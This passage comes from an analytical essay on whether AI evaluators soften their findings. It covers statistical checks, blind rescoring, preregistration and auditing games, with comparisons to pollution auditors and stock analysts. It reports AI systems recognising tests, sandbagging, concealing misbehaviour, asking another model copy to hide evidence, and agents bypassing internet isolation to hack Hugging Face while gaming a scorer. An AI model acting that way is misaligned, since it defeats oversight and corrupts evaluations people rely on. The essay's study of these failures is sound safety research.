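Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles this probability to 37%, so the completions on this range alone do not establish that the newer checkpoint was better. It probably was, since it also completed a second simulated attack that the earlier one never had. Evaluators would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%.

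The same calculation applies if two evaluators test one model and the first reports 3 completions out of 10 while the second reports 6. A critic could not infer from that gap alone that the first evaluator had held back. Comparing the average number of steps completed would use more of the evidence, because an attempt that failed at step 31 would count for more than one that failed at step 2.

Time horizons are also noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." An estimate of 8 hours from another evaluator would be consistent with METR's result.

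### When weaker testing is the softening

To rule out weaker testing as an innocent explanation for milder findings, investigators usually compare only evaluators that tested equally hard, or adjust the scores statistically for effort. But an evaluator that fears a bad result can soften its findings by testing less hard, and controlling for effort then removes part of the effect the investigators are looking for.

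There are three causal paths from a developer's terms to a milder report:

- The developer gives a new evaluator little time and little access. The evaluator tests less, finds less and reports less. Those same terms also tend to go to firms that depend heavily on the developer.
- Dependence makes the evaluator afraid, so it tests less than its terms allow and finds less.
- Dependence makes the evaluator afraid, so it describes what it found more gently.

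A confounder is a variable that is linked to the supposed cause and affects the outcome for a separate reason, as the developer's terms do on the first path. A mediator is a variable that the cause works through, as dependence works through testing on the second. Elicitation is part of both paths, so adjusting for how hard an evaluator tested removes both, although the investigator wants to remove only the first.

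Suppose one evaluator has guaranteed access to a model and 20 days to test it. Another depends on the developer, which allows it 15 days, but it stops after 10 because it fears what the remaining tests would show. Assume the evidence supports a severity score of 2 plus 0.2 for each day of testing, and the dependent evaluator's gentle wording lowers its score by a further 0.5.

| | Guaranteed access | Dependent |
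|---|---|---|
| Days allowed | 20 | 15 |
| Days used | 20 | 10 |
| Severity that the evidence supports | 6 | 4 |
| Severity published | 6 | 3.5 |

The published scores differ by 2.5 points. One point comes from the five days that the developer withheld, another from the five days that the evaluator chose not to use, and half a point from the wording. The evaluator has therefore softened its findings by 1.5 points, one point less than the raw gap. An investigator who adjusts for days used would compare the published 3.5 with the 4 that an evaluator with guaranteed access would have published after 10 days, and would find only 0.5 points of softening. Adjusting for days allowed gives the correct 1.5, because an evaluator with guaranteed access would have published a 5 after 15 days.

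In the notation for the full effect of dependence, R(0, e*) is 5, R(0, e) is 4 and R(1, e) is 3.5. The investigator should adjust for the conditions the developer set but not for the choices the evaluator made within them.

Softened findings are harder to separate from weaker testing with real evaluators. SecureBio agreed to five days, OpenAI gave it four, and SecureBio then decided which tests to drop. OpenAI was responsible for the lost day, but SecureBio's agreement to five days could reflect either a rigid release schedule or reluctance to ask for more. The reason for unused days can also be unclear. METR says that its runs often need restarting because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing. If faulty servers had made the dependent evaluator lose its five days, it would have softened its findings by only half a point, yet every number in the table would be the same.

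Comparing only evaluators that tested for the same number of days introduces another bias. A dependent evaluator that kept testing to the last day despite its fear is probably bolder than most, so a sample of such evaluators would make dependence look less harmful than it usually is.

Weak testing also lets an evaluator report truthfully that it found nothing. Kaur compares procedures by how often they would elicit harm from a dangerous model and from a safe one. If the rates are 90% and 10%, a single clean result should lower a reader's probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 10%. If they are 90% and 85%, the same result should lower it only to 40%. An evaluator that wanted to avoid trouble could choose the second procedure and, after a clean result, still accurately report that "we found no evidence of harm." A reader needs both rates, which evaluators can estimate by running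 the same procedure on models whose abilities they already know.

### Models that recognise tests

A mild result can also come from the model itself. Some models can tell that they are being tested and behave better because of it, and some have deliberately underperformed to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November that OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

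A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which gives an investigator another innocent explanation for a bland report, and one that is hard to measure. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, and its rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) notes that standard access does not allow this experiment, and asks developers to give outside evaluators the same kinds of access as their own testers. Two equally frank evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions because only one had the access needed to check for this effect.

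Softened findings can also be hard to detect when a model may know it is being tested. An evaluator that knows its scenarios look artificial can run them anyway and report the good behaviour it saw, or dismiss an alarming result by saying the model may have been reacting to the test. Either decision can be honest, so an investigator has to check whether the evaluator was as sceptical of reassuring results as of alarming ones.

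### Scoring the same transcripts again

The most direct way to check the scoring is to have other people repeat it without knowing whose model they are judging. The investigator takes a random sample of transcripts, including runs the evaluator did not flag, removes the developer and model names, and mixes in transcripts from other developers' models. At least two people then independently score each transcript under the evaluator's written rule.

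The blind scores are most informative when the investigator compares them across developers. Suppose an evaluator labelled 20 of 100 runs of a partner's model as cheating, while the blind scorers counted 35. If the evaluator also labelled 20 of 100 runs of another company's model as cheating and the blind scorers counted 22, it found 15 fewer than the blind scorers for its partner and 2 fewer for the other company. General leniency cannot explain that difference of 13 runs. Ambiguous behaviour specific to the partner's model might explain it, so the scorers should also record how confident they were in each judgement.

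Blind rescoring catches only softening that happened during scoring, so it misses tests that nobody ran. The scorers may also recognise a model from its style or its developer's tools. The largest obstacle is confidentiality. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under an NDA, so the scorers would need OpenAI's permission to read it, and anyone with that permission has a relationship with OpenAI to protect.

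### Reporting every defensible result

An evaluator can also publish the results of every analysis a reasonable person might choose, which statisticians call a multiple-specification or multiverse analysis. METR's March post comes close to this for Claude Opus 4.6. METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve and found that reasonable methods gave time horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5. When METR used only its private tasks, which the model's developer could not have seen, the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

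Most of the alternatives lowered the estimates for recent models, so METR's headline figure for Opus 4.6 was near the top of the range. METR could have justified several methods that made Anthropic's model look less capable, but it did not use them for the headline figure. An investigator could check many reports and record where each headline figure falls within its range. If an evaluator's headline figures were usually near the less alarming end for its partners but in the middle for other companies, it would need to explain the difference.

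The ranges also show which choices affect the estimates most. The choice of curve changed the Opus 4.6 estimate 1.5-fold, while the treatment of cheating changed the GPT-5.6 Sol estimate 24-fold, so a dispute about the GPT-5.6 Sol report should focus on how to treat cheating.

But someone has to decide which analyses are defensible, and an evaluator could leave out an alarming one or add several mild ones. Twelve curves, two sets of tasks and three rules for handling cheating make 72 combinations, and a worrying result is easy to overlook among them. The range also covers only the evidence the evaluator collected. An evaluator that stopped after 10 of its 15 days could publish all 72 results and still miss what the last five days would have shown.

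### Fixing the protocol beforehand

Only a commitment made before testing addresses the possibility that an evaluator avoided some tests. The evaluator would write down the model version, tools, token budget, number of attempts, scoring rule and reasons for stopping early, and give a copy to someone outside the company. Readers could then see which planned tests are missing from the report. In the example, a plan for 15 days of testing would have shown that five days went unused.

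Evaluators can't plan everything, because they have to learn how a new model behaves before they can test it well. METR handles this by choosing its harness on a small set of development tasks, then running the main evaluation on a separate, larger set. An evaluator could send its plan to an outside registrar between those two stages. If it later departs from the plan, for instance because a task is broken, it can record the change and the reason before seeing how the change affects the score.

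A fixed protocol can become too weak within months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A token budget that was generous for last year's models may understate what this year's can do, as McFadyen and colleagues found. It is better to fix a rule than a number, such as raising the budget until the success rate stops climbing. If the evaluator also publishes the whole curve of success against tokens, others can read off the score at whatever budget another evaluator used. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends comparing results this way, by applying a lower budget afterwards to the same completed run. Researchers can't apply a higher one, so if an evaluator stopped early, later comparisons can't go beyond the budget it used.

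A timid evaluator can also commit to weak tests from the start and then follow its plan exactly. Registering the plan would make it public before the results were known, when other evaluators could still object that the tests were too easy. For an unreleased model, though, the developer may not let outsiders see the plan until testing is over.

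## Judging candour when no one knows how dangerous the model is

A registered plan can show that an evaluator ran the tests it promised, but not that its verdict was right. In some fields, later outcomes show whether a verdict was right. A credit rating is a claim about how likely a borrower is to repay, and after some years anyone can count how many highly rated borrowers defaulted. When METR agrees with Anthropic that a model poses a very low risk of catastrophe, nobody can check the verdict this way. No model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these reports discuss, which is what we should expect if the risk is as low as METR thinks.

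Even ground truth, an independent record of the right answer, would not by itself settle whether an evaluator censored itself, because a frank evaluator can be wrong and one that softens its findings can happen to be right. Ground truth would help by showing whether an evaluator's errors tend to overstate or understate the danger, and whether that tendency is stronger when the evaluator depends on the developer.

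### What twenty quiet releases show

Suppose that developers have released 20 models and none has caused a catastrophe. An evaluator put the risk from each release at 1%, and a critic thinks the true figure was 5%. If the releases are independent, the chance of a clean record is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% if the evaluator is right

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% if the critic is right.

The clean record is about 2.3 times as likely on the evaluator's figure as on the critic's. A reader who first thought the two figures equally plausible should now be about 70% confident in the evaluator's. Reaching 95% would take 72 clean releases. If the dispute is between 0.1% and 1%, a clean record over 20 releases is only 1.2 times as likely on the lower figure.

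A single catastrophe in 20 releases would, by count alone, do little more to settle the dispute. The probability of exactly one is about 17% if the risk per release is 1% and 38% if it is 5%, so it would favour the critic by the same factor of 2.3. Investigators' findings about how it happened would matter far more than the count.

These figures also overstate the strength of the evidence. If only the last five of the 20 models were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the ratio falls from 2.3 to about 1.2. If all 20 relied on the same safeguard, and nobody has yet tried to get round it, the 20 uneventful releases count as closer to one observation than to 20. A frank warning can also look exaggerated afterwards, because nothing happens if an evaluator privately tells a developer about a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it.

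### Why frank evaluators disagree

A test measures what a model can do, but a verdict about risk also depends on who might misuse the model, how well the safeguards work and how much risk counts as "low". In a simple version,

risk = chance of a serious attempt × chance that the model makes it succeed × chance that the safeguards fail.

Suppose two evaluators get the same test results and agree that the model would make half of serious attempts succeed. The first puts the chance of an attempt at 10% and the chance that the safeguards fail at 5%, so it estimates the risk at 0.25%. The second puts both chances at 20% and gets 2%. If "low" means below 1%, the first calls the risk low and the second doesn't, and both may be sincere. An evaluator that wanted to please the developer could also reach 0.25%, with a respectable argument for each number. An investigator can ask evaluators to publish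 each factor separately, so that readers can see which one produced the reassuring verdict.

Real verdicts are usually in words, which leaves more room for frank evaluators to disagree. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It also thought that Anthropic's alignment assessment might be weak because the model could recognise tests. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, which gave METR the impression that there might be more. Another frank evaluator could have concluded from the same missed behaviour that nobody had yet shown the risk to be very low.

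METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research involved similar choices. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up one person's work speeds up the whole company by less. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its understanding of the possible obstacles several times and was not confident. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, so the figures could also be too high. An evaluator that trusted the polls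 more, or worried less about this possible limit, would have sounded more alarmed without being more honest.

People in the same organisation can disagree too. In its formal review, METR called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had passed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that from her reading of the later study and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked to have been crossed already. Cotra and the reviewers work for the same organisation, so the gap can't be explained by one organisation depending more than another on Anthropic for access. She was looking at newer evidence, and she may read the threshold differently. She may also have felt freer in a personal post than she would in an official document, so an investigator would want to ask whether the formal review was softened.

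Frank evaluators differ partly because they start with different expectations. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If Greenblatt was forecasting the same quantity that METR estimated at about 2, his forecast was probably too low, although its upper end reaches the bottom of METR's range. A single low forecast is almost no evidence about candour. But forecasts of measurable things can eventually be checked, so an evaluator that published dozens of them would build a track record, which its verdicts about catastrophe lack. An investigator could then check whether its errors leaned more towards understatement for its partners than for other developers.

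### Checking a report against a later incident

An incident soon after a report is usually the closest thing evaluators get to a right answer for checking it. The most obvious example is METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was followed in July by the Hugging Face break-in. METR found an unusually high rate of cheating. It also said that the model had concealed misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR called this "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, reasoning that if OpenAI was noticing and reporting these fairly overt faults, it would probably notice worse ones too. It said it would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

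Weeks later, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so the incident was a much larger case of the cheating METR had described.

Critics can argue that METR saw the warning signs and presented them as good news. Its defenders can reply that METR published them, in a post that OpenAI had to approve, weeks before anyone knew how much they would matter. The "reassuring sign" now looks weaker than the rest of the report, because hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted days. But METR had claimed that OpenAI would detect dangerous tendencies, which is different from stopping an attack in progress. It had also said that ordinary testing before release could not establish whether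 models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

The incident was not a clean test of the June report. OpenAI says that the main driver was a highly capable research model it had used only internally, and that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but METR had tested its abilities more than its alignment. The incident was not a clean test of OpenAI's own assessment either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, rates the GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and describes the safeguards as enough to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The attack began two days later, but the card was describing the safeguards for the public launch, and the models in the incident were running without the full set.

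Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know what happened, that we could have predicted it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role, asks whether people should have seen the incident coming. It argues that earlier tests had shown that such models could carry out an attack like this. The UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, and the security company Irregular had watched it discover unknown flaws in widely used software. The institute had also described a model that tried to get into the test infrastructure after accidentally being given an impossible task. Epoch AI acknowledges that the details would have been hard to predict.

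All of this evidence existed before the attack, but the article's author selected it afterwards. A fair test of whether it predicted the attack would also count equally worrying results that were not followed by one. Hindsight can also mislead readers of METR's work. METR (2026) summarised its spring risk report by saying that AI agents were significantly weaker at tasks requiring strategic judgement, stealth and the ability to model adversaries. This described the agents that companies had in February and March, and METR said in the same summary that they could find software vulnerabilities and finish projects that would take experts weeks. After July, it is easy to misread the statement about the agents' weaknesses as a blunder or a favour to the companies.

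An investigator can reduce hindsight bias by hiding the outcome. She could remove the names and dates from the June report, mix it with METR's reports on other models, and ask technically trained readers who don't follow AI news how likely each model was to be involved in a serious incident within three months. If they rated GPT-5.6 Sol the most worrying, METR had conveyed the danger. If they rated it average, she would have a reason to compare the wording with METR's private notes. That rating still wouldn't prove that METR had softened the report, since METR might itself have underestimated the danger.

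Incidents are probably more useful for the documents they bring to light than for the verdicts they seem to confirm or refute. If OpenAI's records showed that METR knew in June of a serious precursor and left it out, that would be direct evidence of an omission, though we would still need to learn who decided on it and why. The joint investigation of the incident can't show this, because OpenAI limited its scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents from training. Two of its three investigators were also METR staff, who were not well placed to judge whether METR's June report had been too mild.

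### Measuring real outcomes in a trial

For some dangers, researchers can stage a safe version of the outcome. Evaluators often infer from written tests that a model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half also had the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off.

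The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone did so, and four of the 77 with AI.

| People who completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

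Nine successes are too few to give a critic of alarmist evaluators much support, even though the forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate and it did not raise it at all. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. By the formula used above for rates of unfavourable reports, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 400 people in each group, five times as many as took part.

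Other measures favoured the AI group somewhat. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Two frank evaluators could therefore cite this trial for opposite conclusions, one based on the main measure and the other on people's partial progress.

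The trial also leaves open how dangerous current models are. It ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the paper came out in February 2026. The participants were novices at using AI as well as at laboratory work. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial measured one factor in the risk, how much a model adds to a novice's ability, but not how many people would try or how well the safeguards work.

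The trial's design makes it especially useful as a check on other people's candour. The team registered its main measure in advance, an independent statistician handled the random assignment, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI. The researchers lowered the bar for success in one task after the sessions had ended, which would look suspicious in most evaluations, but they did so before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour either side. The trial had ties to the AI industry. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, and one author works at METR. Both funders had a representative on the advisory board and commented on the design, but had no authority over it. The main reason to trust the trial is therefore its blinding rather than its independence.

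### Testing again after release

Once a model is public, other people can test it without asking the developer for early access. These later tests matter because evaluators often cannot establish before release whether a model is safe, and developers need not listen to them, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out. If an evaluator reported that a model could not do something, and three independent groups soon got it to do that with ordinary tools and a similar budget, the report was wrong. If the evaluator's early reports were repeatedly too mild about models from developers it depended on, but about right for others, a critic would have reason to suspect self-censorship.

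A retest should happen soon after the first evaluation, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A later group that succeeds with six months of extra know-how has not shown that the first evaluator could have succeeded. An investigator should therefore limit the later group to the tools and token budget available at the time of the first evaluation. The later group also has to test the same version of the model, because the public version may refuse requests that the evaluator's version would have answered, and the developer may have updated the model since.

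The evaluator can also check itself. METR said it could freely publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol report that depended only on information that had since become public. An evaluator in that position could rewrite those parts a few months after release, without the developer's review. Any difference in severity would be worth explaining, though the evaluator would still have a reason to soften the rewrite, because it would want to be invited back. This method can't check claims about a developer's internal monitoring, because releasing a model doesn't give the public access to the company's systems. It also can't check claims about how models behave when they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results apply much beyond the settings in which evaluators tested the model.

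### Models with a planted flaw

Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask evaluators to find it, an exercise called an auditing game. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they know what an accurate report would say.

Evaluators have had mixed results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams succeeded. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute led later that year. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide some of their ability. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages, meant to mislead the testers. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the models that hid its ability and accused all three harmless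 ones.

The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and their score rose to two out of five. Coin tosses would have averaged two and a half. Training on a single correct example brought out the hidden ability every time, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate error rates from one team and so few models, but the direction of the errors is still useful. These testers had no developer to please and nothing to lose by raising an alarm, and they raised too many. Anyone who compared them with a more cautious evaluator might have accused the cautious one of softening its findings.

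Sheshadri and colleagues trained many more models, 56 in all, for *AuditBench*. Each was trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best additional tool. The rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 87% of runs against the easiest kind of model, but the tool gave it almost no advantage against the hardest.

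The results show how much an evaluator can miss without any fear. An evaluator in a real dispute who had missed half the flaws that later came to light would be unremarkable by the standard of *AuditBench*. But nobody knows which of the planted flaws a real one resembles, so the 35.5% rate can't serve as a benchmark for real reports. The scoring was also generous. An evaluator that published ten guesses about a client's model would look reckless, even if one was right.

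Games like these measure skill but not candour, because the players know they are in a game. An evaluator that regularly softens its reports for clients has every reason to be frank when the only consequence is a score. To measure candour, a developer would have to include a model with a planted flaw in the evaluator's ordinary work, without saying that it is a test.

Suppose an evaluator reports 70% of the flaws planted in models when it knows it is being tested, but only 45% when it believes it is doing ordinary work for a developer it depends on. Some of that drop may be slackness, since people try harder when they know they are being marked. If the evaluator reports 62% when it believes the models come from a company it has no ties to, slackness explains 8 points of the drop and dependence explains the other 17. This assumes that the planted flaws are equally hard to find in all three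 cases.

The practical obstacles are large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 62% would require about 130 models with planted flaws in each of those two conditions, and *AuditBench* has only 56. Both the 2025 sandbagging game and *AuditBench* used Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta that no evaluator would mistake for an unreleased frontier model. A developer would have to plant the flaw in its own best model instead, and would then know the answers to a test of its own evaluator. Someone would also have to reveal the planted flaw before publication, so that the public didn't read a warning about an invented flaw. The investigator would therefore see the evaluator's nearly finished draft but not any softening in the last days before release.

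Secrecy would not last long either. After the first unannounced test, evaluators would wonder whether any alarming result had been planted, and a timid evaluator that suspected so would report it frankly. Softened reports would become harder to measure, though probably less common.

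## How softened reports were exposed in auditing, finance and medicine

Economists have run something close to this unannounced test on working auditors and measured how far the auditors had softened their reports. Researchers in finance and medicine have also exposed biased reporting, usually without an experiment, by finding a second version of the same judgement or a date on which the rules changed. Investigators of AI evaluators rarely have either kind of evidence.

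### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to file a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as Anthropic does with Accenture. Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Auditors often charged less than it cost to collect the readings, so some presumably weren't taking any.

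*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed these terms for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. Each of the 233 was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The other plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen but not when. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more. Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check.

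Under the old system, 93% of the auditors' readings for particulate matter (soot and dust) were within the legal limit, compared with 41% of the colleges' readings. Among the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors' clustering alone would have proved little, because plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most plants already met. In either case, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

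Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The reform cut that gap by 23 points, to about 5. Some of the original gap could be due to honest mistakes, such as those of an auditor with poor equipment. The change in auditors' working terms caused the 23-point drop, since plants were assigned to the new terms at random.

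Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new terms than at one of its ordinary clients. Because the firm was the same in both cases, this difference can't be explained by the reform attracting better auditors. The comparison is about as close as anyone has come to seeing what one evaluator would report under each system. The evidence is weaker on a stricter measure, which compares each firm only with itself and subtracts the colleges' readings. On that measure, the new terms raised reported pollution by 0.15 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.10, which could be chance.

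Plants under the new terms also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. Comparing only the auditors' reports would therefore have underestimated the softening. Reported pollution was just 0.10 standard deviations higher under the new terms, but the difference was 0.21 once the researchers subtracted the colleges' readings, which they could do for a smaller set of plants. A frank AI evaluator's report could look mild for the same reason, if the developer expected frankness and fixed its model's faults beforehand.

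Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a package, so they can't say how much random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and bonuses each contributed. Reported pollution under the new terms rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers did not assign them at random. About three in ten plants filed no report in a given year. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors had it run longer.

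A separate part of the project suggests that extra scrutiny does not always work. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives early results on plants that the regulator's inspection teams visited about four times a year instead of two. Those plants received more citations for violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because a visit is still several steps away from a penalty.

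The Gujarat auditors also had a cruder motive than the one critics attribute to AI evaluators. A plant could make payment depend on the result, so some auditors were in effect selling clean reports. An evaluator such as METR takes no payment and worries instead about future access, so the experiment is better evidence about arrangements in which the developer chooses and pays the evaluator.

### Stock analysts and access to managers

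Stock analysts depend on access, much as AI evaluators do. They work for banks and brokers, forecasting companies' earnings and recommending that investors buy or sell. In the United States, company managers could once tell a favoured analyst things they told nobody else. A manager who disliked a recommendation could stop returning the analyst's calls, cancel meetings or refuse to answer questions on conference calls, according to accounting researcher Dawn Matsumoto in the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). Since October 2000 a federal rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, has prohibited companies from giving important information only to selected analysts.

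Outsiders can't see which analysts managers talk to privately, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked at earnings forecasts instead. An analyst who gets more information from managers should forecast more accurately than her rivals. The study used roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002 and compared each analyst's relative accuracy before and after she issued one. Before Regulation FD took effect, analysts who had made more favourable recommendations improved more than those who had made less favourable ones, so companies apparently rewarded favourable recommendations with information. The study found no such difference after the rule took effect.

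The disappearance of the gap after the rule suggests that the information came from the companies. Without the rule, the gap could have had an innocent explanation, because an analyst who has studied a company closely may both like it more and forecast its earnings better, with no help from its managers. But close study should have been as useful in 2001 as in 1999. Although the rule applied to everyone, only the analysts whom managers had favoured lost anything by it, so the others served as the comparison.

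The result after the rule is less certain than the one before it. The sample covers about seven years before the rule but only 20 months after it, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected. Share prices were also falling in those 20 months as the technology boom ended, which may have changed how managers treated analysts.

Access to managers remained valuable. Green, Jame and colleagues (2014), in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, studied investor conferences at which brokers bring companies' managers together with investors. When a broker hosted a company at its conferences, its analysts' recommendation changes moved that company's share price more, particularly in the days after the conference, and the broker's earnings forecasts were more accurate. This doesn't contradict Chen and Matsumoto, who had asked whether companies gave more access to flattering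 analysts, not whether access helped analysts. Because access still helped them, managers still had something to withhold under the rule.

Chen and Matsumoto showed that analysts lost access to information after issuing negative reports. A critic of AI evaluators would also have to show that evaluators soften their reports to avoid such punishment. Chen and Matsumoto did not identify any analyst who toned down a recommendation, though Matsumoto infers that analysts who expect to lose information after a negative report may be less inclined to issue one. Their method can't observe this directly, because an analyst who was afraid to write "sell" appears in the data as someone who wrote "hold" and kept her access.

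Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, examined the forecasts themselves. Some analysts started with an optimistic forecast and then cut it below what the company would earn just before the announcement, which allowed managers to beat expectations. Before the fair-disclosure rule, these analysts were less likely to lose their jobs, and their forecasts were more accurate than other analysts'. Pleasing managers probably earned them better information, which more than made up for the bias. An AI evaluator with deep access could likewise publish reports that are softened but still more informative than anything an outsider could write, so a good record for accuracy doesn't show that its reports weren't softened.

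### The Global Settlement and the internal emails

The most damaging evidence against analysts came from their own emails. In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, published emails in which Henry Blodget, a well-known internet analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch, privately disparaged shares he was recommending to the public. The following year, ten large investment banks agreed to separate their research from their investment-banking business as part of the Global Settlement with regulators.

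Emails like these come close to showing what an analyst would have published if candour had carried no penalty, because the same analyst wrote the email and the report from the same evidence, sometimes in the same week. But a prosecutor publishes the worst emails from a very large number, and a rude remark to a colleague isn't always a considered judgement. The emails established that some analysts had misled investors, but not how common this was. Spitzer could also compel the bank to hand them over, which no academic can do.

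Researchers then tried to measure whether analysts in general became franker. Saenyasiri's dissertation, *Essays on Analyst Behavior*, found that analysts' earnings forecasts were too optimistic around the world, and that in the United States the bias fell after the fair-disclosure rule and again after the settlement. The dissertation includes 40 other countries for comparison. Related work by Saenyasiri and Armen Hovakimian, summarised by LeCompte, also found that American forecasts were optimistic over the period from 1984 to 2006 as a whole.

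Anyone can check an analyst's forecasts for bias once the company announces its earnings, but recommendations are harder to interpret. In *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD and the Global Settlement*, Chen and Palmon replicated an older study and found that recommendations have responded more evenly to good and bad news since those two reforms. The older study had found that before 2000, analysts downgraded companies more often than they upgraded them after major bad news, so they weren't simply keeping quiet about it. But an analyst risks little by downgrading a company whose troubles are already public. Neither study isolates how analysts handle bad news that only they know, which is the test of their candour.

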